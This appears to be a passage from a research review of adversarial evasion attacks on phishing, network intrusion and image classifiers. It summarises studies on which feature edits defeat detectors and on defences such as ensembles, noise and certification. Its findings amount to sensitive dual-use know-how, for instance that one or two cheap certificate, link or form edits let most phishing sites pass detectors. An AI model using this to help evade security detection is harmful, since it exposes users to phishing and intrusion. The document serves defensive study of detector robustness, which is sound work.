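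The ranking method made little difference for the first three detectors and some difference for the trees. Gressel and colleagues concluded that n and ε matter far more. But all five methods are meant to find important features, so their similar results don't show that unimportant features would work as well. The study didn't test randomly chosen features.

For the real pages, they added only invisible content, so that each page would look and work as before. This left eight features they could change, and the average success rate fell to 13.05 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives 52 per cent, but its abstract and table of results support the lower figure.) Logistic regression went from one of the easiest detectors to evade to the hardest, perhaps because the attack could no longer change the features it relied on most. Changing one feature could also change another. Adding images, for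 example, increased the amount of text in the page's code.

### Top features against random ones

In *Building Robust Phishing Detection System* (2020), Lee, Ye and colleagues compared the effect of changing important features with that of changing random ones. They collected 110,090 legitimate and 32,159 phishing pages and trained a random forest on 51 features of each page's address and code. For half of the phishing pages in the test set, they replaced the values of certain features with those of a randomly selected legitimate page.

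They measured the damage by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the percentage of flagged pages that are phishing, and recall is another name for the detection rate. The area is close to 1 if the detector can find nearly all the phishing with few false alarms. Replacing 20 random features lowered it from 0.991 to 0.972. Replacing the ten most important features instead lowered it to 0.940, and replacing the 20 most important, to 0.892.

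Choosing the top 20 therefore did about five times as much damage as choosing 20 at random. Both attacks changed the same number of features and took the new values from legitimate pages, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of which features were chosen. It doesn't control for the size of each change, since copying a value can change one feature much more than another.

A random set of 20 features would contain about eight of the top 20 on average, yet changing a random set lowered the detection rate only a fifth as much as changing the top 20. The forest could probably still use the important features that were left unchanged. An attacker facing this kind of detector may have to change many of the important features together before the detection rate drops much.

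### A price for every edit

An important feature may be hard for a phisher to change. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) assigned a cost to each edit and calculated the lowest-cost way to evade each detector.

The study used a public dataset from the University of California, Irvine, containing 11,055 websites, 4,898 of them phishing. Each site has 30 features with three possible values: −1 for suspicious, 0 for neutral and +1 for legitimate. The dataset dates from 2015 and lacks newer signals, such as how closely a page resembles a known brand's site.

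The attacker can raise a feature but not lower it, so every edit makes the site look more legitimate. The table gives the costs.

| Kind of feature | Examples | One step up | From −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Security certificate, links, forms | 1 | 2 |
| Semi-domain | Length of domain registration, presence in Google's index | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | Age of domain, traffic, page rank | 4 | 8 |

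A cost of 1 means the phisher can make the change within a day, and a cost of 4 means it takes several weeks. Allagan and colleagues cite a study in which 95 per cent of phishing campaigns had ended within 72 hours, so few phishers could wait for the slower changes. They also use a strict version of the table, in which infrastructure features can't reach +1.

These costs amount to an L1 budget with a different weight for each feature. A uniform attack is impossible here because raising all 30 features by one step would cost at least 30, and the search stops at a total cost of 18.

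The minimal evasion cost of a phishing site is the lowest total cost of any set of edits that makes the detector label it legitimate. Suppose a site has to lower its score by 4, and all its features are at −1. Each step up lowers the score by 2 for the certificate, 1 for the links, and 3 for the domain's age. Raising the age to +1 is enough but costs 8. Raising the certificate by one step and the links by two costs 3. Raising only the certificate, to +1, costs 2, which is the minimum. Although the domain's age has the largest effect per step, the certificate has the highest leverage because it lowers the score most per unit of cost.

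Allagan and colleagues find this minimum with uniform-cost search, a standard way of finding the shortest path through a network. The program keeps a list of edited versions of the site, sorted by cost. It runs the detector on the lowest-cost version and stops if the detector labels it "legitimate". Otherwise, it adds every version that one more edit could produce and tests the next one on the list. Because no edit has a negative cost, the first version to pass has the lowest cost of any that would pass. Unlike a greedy search, this method also finds pairs of edits that work only together.

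### Where the cheapest edits fall

To see whether attackers keep changing the same features, Allagan and colleagues define a robustness concentration index as the share of edits, across all the cheapest evasions, that falls on the three most edited features. If the cheapest evasions for ten sites contain 20 edits, with nine on the certificate, five on links, three on forms and three elsewhere, the index is 17/20, or 0.85. If the edits fell evenly on all 30 features, it would be 0.10.

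They trained four kinds of detector and tested them on 300 phishing sites that all four had caught. The table gives the results with all 30 features and the ordinary costs. The middle half is the range left after excluding the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters.

| Detector | Accuracy without attack | Median evasion cost | Middle half of costs | Share of edits on top three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
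| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 2 | 1 to 2 | 96% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 2 | 2 to 3 | 84% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3% | 2 | 2 to 2 | 89% |
| XGBoost | 96.5% | 2 | 2 to 3 | 82% |

Every site could evade every detector within the budget. A cost of 2 covers only surface edits, and at most two of them, so a typical phishing site needed one or two quick changes to pass. Under the strict costs, the medians were the same and the top three features accounted for 78 to 98 per cent of the edits.

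The detectors differed more than their identical medians suggest. At least a quarter of the sites needed only one step to evade logistic regression, while about a quarter needed three or more to evade the random forest or XGBoost. Better detectors gave slightly more protection, but evading them still took few steps.

Some of the concentration comes from the cost table, since more than half of the evasions cost too little to include anything except surface features. But Allagan and colleagues also multiplied the surface costs by four for the gradient-boosted trees, so that a surface step cost as much as an infrastructure step. The same three features, describing the site's links, certificate and forms, still received 82 per cent of the edits, so they must also have a large effect on the detector.

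Allagan and colleagues didn't compare the cheapest edits with random ones. Every permitted edit already goes in the useful direction, so random surface edits of the same total cost would be a good test of how much the choice of feature matters. They did test a greedy search limited to 50 queries. Against the gradient-boosted trees, it found no evasion at a cost of 2 or less for 30 per cent of sites, compared with 22 per cent for the exact search. An attacker would therefore lose little by using the simpler method.

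### The cost floor

Allagan and colleagues explain the similarity between detectors with a proposition about the lowest-cost edit available, whose cost is c. If a share α of the detected phishing sites can each get past the detector with one edit of cost c, then at least a share α of those sites have a minimal evasion cost of c or less. If α is at least one half, the median minimal evasion cost is also at most c.

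Every site in this group has a successful edit with a cost of c. A site's minimal evasion cost is the lowest cost of any successful set of edits, so for these sites it is at most c. The group makes up a share α of all detected sites, which proves the first part. If the group includes at least half of them, the median minimal evasion cost is also at most c, which proves the second.

In a version of the experiment with seven surface features, 62 per cent of sites needed only one edit of cost 1, so the median cost had to be 1. With all 30 features, only 31 per cent did, so the proposition doesn't determine the median, which Allagan and colleagues measured as 2.

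Changing the type of model may not help, because accurate detectors must give many sites the same label. If the data contain a phishing site and a legitimate site that differ only in their certificates, any detector that labels both correctly must change its answer when the certificate changes, whether it adds up weighted features or combines a hundred decision trees. If many phishing sites have such a legitimate counterpart, every accurate detector will be vulnerable to the same easy edit.

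A different model might do better, because the share α depends on the detector. A detector that ignored the certificate couldn't be fooled by changing it, although it would get one of those two sites wrong. Allagan and colleagues extend their result to several detectors only by assuming that at least a share α of sites can get past each one with a single cheapest edit. They also tested only ordinary models, and weight capping might raise the cost of evasion.

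### Removing the cheap path

A designer can try to remove the easy edits by choosing different features. Allagan and colleagues tested a set of eight features that relied mostly on infrastructure but still included the certificate. Under the ordinary costs, the certificate was nearly always the first feature to change, and this one easy edit kept the median evasion cost at 2 despite the harder features.

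Under the strict costs, 18 per cent of sites could no longer evade the random forest within the budget, compared with 17 per cent for the gradient-boosted trees and 19 per cent for XGBoost. The median cost for sites that could still evade detection was still 2. The protected sites already had a certificate value of +1, so the phisher had no low-cost improvement to make.

Logistic regression did not gain this protection, and every site could still evade it. Allagan and colleagues attribute this to other low-effort ways to cross its linear boundary. In a linear model, partial improvements to several features can add up to a successful evasion.

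The protection also reduced XGBoost's accuracy on unaltered sites, from 96.5 per cent with 30 features to 90.4 per cent with eight. The protection depends on the assumption that a phisher can never make infrastructure look fully legitimate, but one who takes over an established website might immediately get an old domain and steady traffic.

The exact costs matter less than their order. Doubling the surface costs doubled the median for the gradient-boosted trees, while randomly changing every cost by up to 20 per cent left it at 2. Moving the certificate into the semi-domain group raised the median from 2 to 3 with the eight-feature set but had no effect with all 30 features, because the attacker could use other surface features instead.

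If the attacker could lower features as well as raise them, the minimum cost would stay the same or fall, because all the original edits would still be available. However, the experiment changes feature values, not real websites, and side effects like those in the FIGA tests could make the true cost higher or lower.

### Edits made blind

The exact search assumes that the attacker can query the detector without limit. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), in *SpacePhish*, argue that most phishers wouldn't go to that trouble, because phishing pages are cheap to make, are soon blocklisted, and don't fool most visitors.

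Attacks on phishing-site detectors differ in the access they require. Anyone can change their own website. Changing the feature values after the detector has extracted them requires breaking into the detector, and changing them after it has checked them for errors requires even deeper access. An attack that sets features to impossible values is therefore realistic only for an intruder with that deeper access.

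The study tested 18 detectors, one for each combination of two datasets, three kinds of model and three sets of features, and repeated the experiment 50 times. In the attack that takes the least effort, the phisher guesses that the detector uses the length of the address and the balance of internal and external links. He changes one or both on his website without ever seeing the detector's output.

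The results varied widely among detectors that used both the address and the page. On the δPhish dataset, changing both features cut logistic regression's detection rate from 86 to 36 per cent, and a random forest's and a neural network's from nearly 95 to about 80 per cent. On the Zenodo dataset, logistic regression again did badly, while the neural network's loss was small but statistically significant. The random forest showed no significant loss (p = 0.22, meaning a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 22 per cent of the time).

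Some blind edits made phishing sites easier to detect. A random forest that used only the address caught 56 per cent of the δPhish sites before the attack and about 84 per cent after it. The phisher had changed a feature that mattered, but in the direction that made the sites look more like phishing.

The most demanding attacks reversed many feature values inside the detector and defeated most of the detectors that used both kinds of information. But on Zenodo, reversing only the page features had little effect on the random forest or the neural network, because neither relied much on those features.

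In *Multi-SpacePhish*, Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti later combined changes to the website with changes inside the detector. Some combinations lowered the detection rate from 95 per cent to zero.

Feedback from the detector can make changes to the website alone almost as effective. In *Adversarial attacks on phishing webpage detectors via heuristic search techniques*, Lo Re, Morana and Rizzo also used Zenodo and δPhish, but let the attacker test different sequences of edits on the detector. Average detection fell from 80 to 5 per cent on Zenodo and from 82 to 3 per cent on δPhish. Their method needed up to 70 per cent fewer edits than competing attacks. The detectors weren't identical to those in *SpacePhish*, but the much larger drops suggest that seeing which edits work helps a phisher a great deal.

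### Training on noisy features

Lee and colleagues tried to make their random forest less dependent on its top features by adding noise to the training data. They randomly flipped some yes-or-no values and shifted numbers within their usual range. A noisy feature is less predictive, so the trees rely less on it and more on others. Weight capping has a similar aim.

Adding noise to the top ten features protected the forest from an attack on the original forest's top 20. But when the attacker changed the new forest's own top 20 features, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.987 to 0.791, lower than the original forest's 0.892 under the equivalent attack. The noise changed which features the forest relied on but did not make its reliance on them more even.

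Lee and colleagues therefore trained 11 forests, each with noise in a different selection of features. They tested picking a forest at random for each page and taking a majority vote. The table shows the area under the curve when the attacker alters half of the phishing pages. In the last row, the attacker trains all 11 forests himself and picks the features that appear most often in the forests' top-20 lists.

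| Features changed | Original forest | Random pick | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.987 |
| 20 at random | 0.972 | 0.945 | 0.966 |
| Top 20 of one forest | 0.892 | 0.900 | 0.947 |
| 20 most common across the forests | Not tested | 0.932 | 0.950 |

The vote cut the damage from the attack on one forest's top features by more than half, with almost no loss of performance on unaltered pages. Against random changes, the vote did slightly worse than the original forest. Picking a forest at random helped much less, because each page was still classified by a single forest that relied most on a few features.

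With a support vector machine, the noise reduced ordinary performance and gave no extra protection. Lee and colleagues also left for future work any attacks that use the detector's output. A phisher who could query the detector wouldn't need to know which features each forest relied on. He could look for the easiest edits that changed the majority vote, and they didn't measure how much effort those edits would take.

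## Network intrusion detectors: where small changes do little

Network intrusion detectors search traffic for attacks such as password guessing, scans for open ports, and floods of requests that overwhelm a server. Because the attacked machine sends some of this traffic, an intruder controls less of what the detector examines than a phisher, who builds the whole website. In a 2026 test, small changes to as many as 42 features at once had almost no effect on detectors built from decision trees. Larger changes to a few features defeated such detectors in another study, but it used different data and limits.

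### What an intruder can change

Many machine-learning detectors analyze flows instead of the contents of the traffic, which senders often encrypt. A flow summarizes one connection between two machines. It records how long the connection lasted, how many packets and bytes went each way, how much time passed between packets, and which control flags the packets carried.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, divides 82 flow features into 42 that an attacker can change and 40 that he can't. The attacker controls what his own machine sends, so he can change the number, size and timing of outgoing packets, but he can't control how the victim's machine replies. Zaro also treats the protocol and the flags that open and close a connection as fixed.

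Some features fall between the two groups. The average packet size, for example, covers packets sent in both directions, so the attacker can influence it only through the packets he sends. In a botnet, a network of infected machines that take orders from a server, he may control both ends of the connection.

Features also depend on one another. Suppose a flow lasts 2 seconds and contains 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, so its rates are 5 packets and 2,500 bytes per second. If the attacker stretches it to 5 seconds, the rates fall to 2 packets and 1,000 bytes per second, so one change to the traffic changes three features. A record with the new duration and the old rates would describe a flow that can't exist. Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues therefore adjust the dependent features whenever they attack a single one in *Comprehensive Botnet Detection by Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (2024).

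Attacks that change very few features can easily break these rules. Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022), in *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*, tried two such attacks on a record of Slowloris, which ties up a web server by holding many connections open. One gave a single connection two destination ports. Both added a flag that ends the connection, which would have defeated the purpose of Slowloris.

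An attack can also follow the rules while it changes features. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, learned from training data which features can appear with each network protocol. If their attack switches a connection to a service that runs only on TCP, it also changes the protocol to TCP and sets to zero every feature that TCP doesn't use. Under these rules, a TCP connection could use 112 features and a UDP connection only 27, counting each category as a separate yes-or-no feature.

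### Five features drawn at random

Sheatsley and colleagues tested their attack on NSL-KDD, an old collection of labelled network connections, each described by 41 features. The attack uses gradients to find the most influential feature, changes it, and repeats until a neural network labels the connection harmless. When it could change any feature, it succeeded on 99 to 100 per cent of the malicious connections in one test and changed about four features on average.

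They then limited which features the attacker could control, testing up to 1,500 random sets of each size. The success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled only about 12 features, and with five it was slightly below 50 per cent. These tests used the 317 malicious connections that best represented their type, judged by how confidently the network classified them, so they were probably harder to disguise than most.

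The experiment shows that a small set of features can be enough to defeat a detector even when it isn't the best set. It doesn't compare selective changes with random noise, because the attacker still chose the best changes available within his five features and could move each one as far as its range allowed.

In an earlier run, nearly all the successful attacks had changed the same two features. They set the service to IRC, a chat protocol, and raised a count of operations on access-control files, because both are much more typical of harmless connections in this dataset. Only 23 per cent of random five-feature sets include at least one of these two. Even if all of those sets had worked, about half of the successes must have come from sets that contained neither, so the detector evidently had many weak points.

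Choosing which features to change still seems to have helped. Sheatsley and colleagues also took the features that their attack changed most often and made the same changes to every connection. In some cases, changing three features fooled the network on more than 80 per cent of test connections. The comparison with five random features isn't exact, because the three-feature test wasn't limited to the connections the network was most confident about.

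Both results come from edited records. Sheatsley and colleagues didn't send the altered connections over a network to see whether the attacks would still work, and they argue that this would be hard to judge with such old data. They used random sets of features to get around this problem. If attackers can succeed with many different sets, they can probably avoid changing the features their attacks depend on.

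### Moving the top features into the normal range

Zilouchian, Chavez and Koch (2026), in *Understanding AI Methods for Intrusion Detection and Cryptographic Leakage*, instead ranked the features by permutation importance, which measures how much worse a detector performs when someone shuffles one feature's values. In each malicious connection, they then moved the values of the top 5, 10 or 20 features into the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of harmless traffic. If that range ran from 100 to 10,000 bytes, they would reduce an attack's 50,000 bytes to 10,000 but leave 3,000 bytes unchanged.

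The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.998 to 0.615 with five features changed, 0.579 with ten and 0.631 with 20. At worst, the detector caught 34 per cent of attacks instead of about 99 per cent, and missed more than 41,000.

Changing only the top five features caused 91 per cent of the largest drop, so the detector relied on very few features. Changing 20 did slightly less damage than changing ten, although the 20 included the same ten. This is possibly because the changed values often sit at the edge of the normal range, and a connection with many such values may look unusual again.

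Zilouchian and colleagues did not report a test that changed an equal number of randomly chosen features. Their experiment therefore shows that changing the top-ranked features was enough to defeat the detector, but not how much the ranking contributed. Lee and colleagues ran that control on phishing pages and found that changing the top 20 features did about five times as much damage as changing 20 random ones.

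The edits may also be hard to make in practice. Some of the top features, such as the share of recent connections that failed, describe a group of connections, so an attacker can't change them by editing one connection. Changing the whole group would affect other features too.

### Guided and random changes to real traffic

A detector calculates its features from packets, and finding traffic that would produce a desired set of features is difficult. The attack in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) therefore changes the traffic itself. It alters the gaps between packets and inserts extra packets, without removing or reordering the original ones.

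The attack first uses a neural network to produce sets of features that a substitute detector classifies as harmless but that are close to those of the malicious traffic. It then searches through many altered versions of the traffic, moving towards those whose features are closest to these targets. The attacker knows which features the real detector uses but never sees its output.

For comparison, Han and colleagues spread packets out at random or duplicated random packets. Every attack could add at most one packet for every two originals and extend the traffic to at most five times its original duration. The table shows the percentage of previously detected botnet traffic that got past each detector. The random column gives the better of the two random methods. Some detectors used features calculated for each packet, and others used features of whole flows.

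| Detector | Packet features, random | Packet features, guided | Flow features, random | Flow features, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KitNET (a group of neural networks) | 63 | 99 | 10 | 39 |
| Logistic regression | 15 | 55 | 2 | 41 |
| Decision tree | 14 | 60 | 4 | 31 |
| Support vector machine | 9 | 40 | 22 | 85 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 5 | 45 | 0 | 39 |
| Isolation forest | 1 | 34 | 2 | 37 |

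The guided search outperformed the random methods every time. It also outperformed them against all 12 detectors on traffic from a flooding attack, although it reached only 18 per cent against the isolation forest with packet features, compared with 13 per cent for the better random method.

The guided search could combine delays with inserted packets, while each random method made only one kind of change. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Han and colleagues found that inserting packets at random had no effect on any of their traffic. Knowing which way to change the features seems to matter a great deal. But the experiment can't show whether concentrating the change on a few features would help, because the budget limits packets and time, not the number of features that change.

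The researchers also replayed the altered traffic on a test network. The attacks still had their original effect, though some took longer and the floods were somewhat weaker.

### Small changes to 42 features

Zaro applies random and directed changes to the same features under the same cap, which makes the effect of direction much easier to see. The study uses a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a common dataset of network traffic recorded over five days.

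Zaro trained four detectors. Two are tree ensembles, a random forest with 100 trees and XGBoost with 300. The other two are neural networks, a small convolutional network (1D-CNN) and the FT-Transformer, which is designed for tables of data. Zaro set each detector's threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless flows and ran the experiment with five random samples of the data. Before any attack, every detector caught at least 99.9 per cent of the malicious flows.

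The attacker can change each of the 42 controllable features by at most ε, an L-infinity budget. Zaro puts the features on a logarithmic scale and divides each one by its usual spread. An ε of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double or halve a typical feature, and an ε of 0.5 is enough to multiply or divide it by five. Zaro treats budgets up to 0.2 as realistic and uses 0.5 as a stress test.

The random control moves each feature up or down by ε, with the direction left to chance. The directed attacks work in four ways:

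- The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent (PGD) calculate their changes on a separate neural network, and Zaro then tries the altered flows on all four detectors.
- PGD with full access uses the gradients of the detector it attacks, so it works only on the two neural networks.
- A step-by-step search visits the features in random order, tries moving each one by ε, and keeps any change that lowers the detector's score. It goes through the features twice.
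- A threshold search looks for weak points in the two tree ensembles.

The table shows the percentage of malicious flows that each detector still caught.

| Attack | ε | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 0.2 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Gradient sign, from substitute | 0.2 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| PGD, from substitute | 0.2 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
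| PGD, full access | 0.2 | – | – | 97.0 | 98.7 |
| Step-by-step search | 0.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| Threshold search | 0.2 | 99.7 | 99.7 | – | – |
| Random signs | 0.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Gradient sign, from substitute | 0.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 78.9 | 97.3 |
| PGD, from substitute | 0.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 75.8 | 97.4 |
| PGD, full access | 0.5 | – | – | 22.0 | 82.4 |
| Step-by-step search | 0.5 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 18.7 | 66.7 |
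| Threshold search | 0.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | – | – |

At budgets up to 0.2, each detector still caught between 90.9 and 99.7 per cent of malicious flows under the strongest attack on it. The tree ensembles' detection rates barely changed even at 0.5.

The effect of choosing the direction of each change is clearest for the 1D-CNN. When both attacks could change the same 42 features by up to 0.5, random signs got about 3 per cent of flows past the detector, while PGD with full access got 78 per cent past. The step-by-step search was slightly more effective than PGD, but it could test up to 168 changes for each flow, whereas the random control made only one attempt.

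The step-by-step search also beat PGD at 0.2, although PGD had full access to the networks. The search may have done better because it tried the full step, whereas a gradient gives the slope at only one point. Zaro warns that a stronger attack could lower the neural networks' detection rates further.

Detection also depended on how Zaro divided the data. A random split can put nearly identical flows from one attack into both the training and the test data. When Zaro trained three of the detectors on earlier flows and tested them on later ones, the lowest detection rate at budgets up to 0.2 fell to 98.5 per cent for the random forest, 98.2 for XGBoost and 80.3 for the 1D-CNN. The 1D-CNN's rate without perturbation was also lower, at 96.2 per cent. On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with a random split, the rates under perturbation were 99.8, 99.1 and 96.3 per cent, in the same order.

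Most of the altered flows could not have existed. Zaro checked eight exact relationships between features, such as bytes per second equalling total bytes divided by duration. On average, 74 to 93 per cent of the altered flows broke a given relationship, depending on the attack and the budget, which was as small as 0.05.

Zaro then repeated most of the attacks and recalculated the dependent features after every step. At 0.5, after the step-by-step search, the random forest still detected 99.7 per cent of flows, XGBoost 99.4, the 1D-CNN 20.7 and the FT-Transformer 65.6. None of these rates differed significantly from the earlier ones. The impossible flows therefore hadn't made the attack look much stronger than it was, although a flow that satisfies the eight relationships may still be impossible to produce with real packets.

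### Why the tree ensembles held up

As with the Ethereum detectors, a change affects a decision tree only if it crosses one of the tree's thresholds. Suppose a tree treats flows shorter than 2 seconds as suspicious, and an attack flow lasts half a second. Doubling its length has no effect on that tree. In a forest, the same change may cross thresholds in a few other trees, but the attack evades detection only if enough votes change to bring the total below the forest's threshold.

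This also makes trees harder to test, because an attack that tries only the largest allowed changes can miss a smaller one that works. If a tree classifies durations between 0.7 and 0.9 seconds as harmless, a search that moves the half-second flow straight to 0.95 seconds skips that range.

Zaro's threshold search is meant to avoid this. For each controllable feature, it lists the thresholds within the attacker's reach and tries values just below and just above them, as well as both ends of the allowed range. It tests up to 24 threshold values per feature, keeps the value that gives the lowest score, and goes through the features three times. It did only slightly more damage than the simpler search.

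Greedy searches like this one can miss changes that work only together. Zaro therefore followed earlier work by Kantchelian and colleagues and also used mixed-integer programming, which solves problems where some unknowns must be whole numbers. The program can represent each threshold as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the flow lasts less than 2 seconds. The answers must be consistent across all trees, and every feature must stay within its cap. A solver then looks for a set of answers that would get the flow past the detector. If it proves that none exists, the flow is certified as safe from every attack within the caps.

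At 0.2, Zaro certified at least 99.8 per cent of the tested flows for the random forest and 100.0 per cent, after rounding, for XGBoost. At 0.5, the figures were at least 98.8 and 99.3 per cent. Across all the runs, the solver found 55 successful evasions and left 49 flows undecided. The tree ensembles' resistance within these limits was therefore not just a result of weak searches.

The exact check doesn't show why the trees were so resistant. Small steps may cross few useful thresholds, or the trees may rely mostly on features the attacker can't change. Zaro suggests that many splits use the victim's replies and the connection flags, but hasn't verified this. Running the same check with all 82 features open to change would be a good test. If the trees were still resistant, small steps would be the better explanation.

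### What the cap leaves out

Because Zaro caps the change to each feature, its results can't show whether a few large changes would work better. Under such a cap, an attack on a linear score always does best by moving every useful feature. Trees aren't linear, but the cap still rules out the large changes a selective attack would make.

A change of 0.2 to all 42 features adds up to 8.4 on Zaro's scale. An attacker who put all 8.4 into five features would move each by 1.68, which would multiply a typical feature's value by about 220. A 2-second flow, for example, would last more than seven minutes. Such changes would probably cross many more thresholds, but they could also disrupt the attack or attract attention.

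Resistance to small changes is also a poor guide to how well a detector catches attacks that differ more from its training data. In Zaro's main experiment, the detectors trained without one family of attacks, such as port scans, and were then tested on that family. Averaged over six families, the random forest caught 76.2 per cent of these flows, XGBoost 40.2, the 1D-CNN 25.8 and the FT-Transformer 22.8. XGBoost was as resistant to small changes as the random forest but caught about half as many flows from new families.

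Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2019), in *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks*, came much closer to testing large changes to a few features. They trained six random forests, each to recognise one family of botnet traffic. They then increased the duration, outgoing bytes, incoming bytes or number of packets, alone or in combination, by as little as one unit each and as much as 120 seconds, 1,024 bytes and 100 packets.

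The forests' average detection rate fell from 97 to 26 per cent. It ranged from about 45 per cent for the least damaging size of increase to 11 per cent for the most damaging. The attacker didn't need to query the detector or calculate anything from it, because the same increases applied to every flow.

These forests were probably easier to evade than Zaro's for several reasons. They used only 20 features, and Apruzzese and colleagues recalculated any that depended on the ones they edited, so changing all four chosen features could alter nine of the 20. The attacker also controlled both ends of the connection, so could change the incoming bytes too. Adding one second to a very short flow can multiply its duration many times, which Zaro's cap would not allow.

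The 2019 experiment had no control with random features or random directions. It shows that trees can be vulnerable to changes in a few features, but not that spreading the same total change across more features would have done less damage.

Vitorino and colleagues found that large, widespread changes can defeat a random forest too. They used the original CIC-IDS2017 data and gave each numerical feature a 60 per cent chance of changing. When a feature changed, it normally moved up or down at random by 10 to 30 per cent of its valid range. If durations ran from 0 to 120 seconds, the change would be 12 to 36 seconds, far longer than a half-second flow. Some categories also changed, to combinations that already occurred in the data.

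One round of changes lowered the accuracy of Vitorino's random forest on malicious flows by about 33 per cent, and after up to 50 rounds its accuracy was very low. Zaro's random signs had no visible effect on a random forest trained on the corrected data. The comparison isn't exact, because Vitorino's forest also had to name the type of attack and Zaro's used a different threshold. But the larger steps and repeated attempts probably explain much of the difference. Changing many features may therefore be an effective attack on trees if the changes are large enough.

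Mixed-integer programming could also find the best attack when the limit is on the number of changed features or the sum of the changes, rather than on the size of each change. That would allow the same kind of matched test that the Ethereum detectors need.

### Relying on features out of reach

If trees resist attacks by relying on features that the attacker can't change, a designer could try to build in that protection. Apruzzese and colleagues tested the simplest version by training the forests without the four features they had edited. On ordinary traffic, the average detection rate fell from 97 to 90 per cent, and precision fell from 98 to 85 per cent. Features calculated from the missing four, such as bytes per second, seem to have stayed in the model, so an attacker could probably still have influenced it.

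Han and colleagues simulated their own attack, measured how far each feature moved towards its harmless-looking target, and removed the 20 per cent of features that were easiest to manipulate. This reduced the evasion rate by more than half in most cases, while the F1 score stayed within 5 per cent of its original value. But Demontis and colleagues found that using fewer features made an Android malware detector easier to evade. Both results make sense if evasion depends mainly on how hard the remaining features are to change.

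Apruzzese and colleagues preferred to keep all the features and make the forest's predictions less certain. They trained one forest and recorded the share of its trees that classified each flow as malicious. They then trained a second forest to predict that share instead of a simple yes or no. The second forest detected 98 per cent of malicious flows on ordinary traffic and 52 per cent under attack, twice the original forest's 26 per cent. Adding some of the altered flows to the original forest's training data worked almost as well, at 50 per cent. With either defence, directly changing at most four features still hid about half of the botnet traffic.

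## Few-pixel attacks on image classifiers

Zaro let an attacker change 42 traffic features, but none by much. In few-pixel attacks on image classifiers, by contrast, the attacker may change only a handful of pixels but can give each of them any colour. Almost any pixel can take any value without spoiling the file, so the attacker's main problem is finding the pixels that affect the classifier's output. He can't try every combination, because a 32-by-32 image has about nine trillion sets of five pixels.

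### Scoring pixels with a saliency map

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, described an early solution, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack. It is class-targeted, and the attacker needs to know the network's structure and weights. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the scoring formula, and *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes the loop around it:

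1. Calculate how fast each class's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. These slopes form a table called the Jacobian.
2. Give each pixel a saliency score. The score is 0 if brightening the pixel would lower the wanted class or raise the other classes taken together. Otherwise, it is the slope for the wanted class times the size of the combined slope for the others.
3. Brighten the pixel with the highest score and remove it from the search. (A second version of the map finds pixels to darken.)
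4. Recalculate the slopes for the altered image and repeat until the network gives the wanted label or the budget runs out.

Suppose the attacker wants a network to read a handwritten 3 as an 8, and has to choose between three pixels.

| Pixel | Slope for "8" | Combined slope for other digits | Saliency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.09 |

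The attacker changes pixel A first. Brightening pixel B would raise the score for "8" fastest, but it would also raise the scores for the other digits, so the saliency map excludes it.

On the MNIST digits, the attack made the classifier output the attacker's chosen label 97.1 per cent of the time. It changed an average of 4.02 per cent of the pixels, or about 32 of 784.

### One pixel, flat boundaries and random swaps

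Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that changing 4 per cent of an image can be obvious to a person. They instead looked for a single pixel to change to fool the classifier, using only the probabilities it returns. Their search starts with 400 candidates, each a position and a colour. Each round combines existing candidates to make 400 new ones, and a new candidate replaces its parent if it works better.

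Changing one pixel changed the label of an average of 68 per cent of pictures across three networks. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, but from a version of the test set in which some images were already blurred or contained stray bad pixels. On the original test set, a more restricted attack had success rates between 23 and 35 per cent.

*SparseFool* (2018) treats the boundary between classes as flat near the image and looks for a change with a small L1 norm, which tends to leave most pixels unchanged. In *σ-zero* (2025), Cinà, Villani and colleagues ran it on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L-infinity attacks. It succeeded with 24 or fewer changed colour values on only 19 per cent of images.

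Sparse-RS is a random search that uses no gradients. It starts with a random set of pixels, repeatedly swaps some of them for others with random extreme colours, and keeps a swap only if it brings the classifier closer to an error. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that changing five pixels this way reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on test images to 6.8 per cent.

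Sparse-PGD adapts projected gradient descent to a limit on how many pixels can change. It scores each pixel on how strongly it belongs in the changed set, adjusts the scores and the colours by following the gradient, and cuts the set back to the allowed size. Its two versions calculate the gradient differently, and both accept every step without checking whether it helped.

### A smooth count of changed values

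Gradient methods have trouble with the L0 norm because it has no useful slope. Shrinking a change from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the count the same, and the count drops only when the change reaches exactly zero. Cinà and colleagues' attack, σ-zero (sigma-zero), therefore replaces the count with a smooth approximation. A change of size e counts as

e² / (e² + 0.001)

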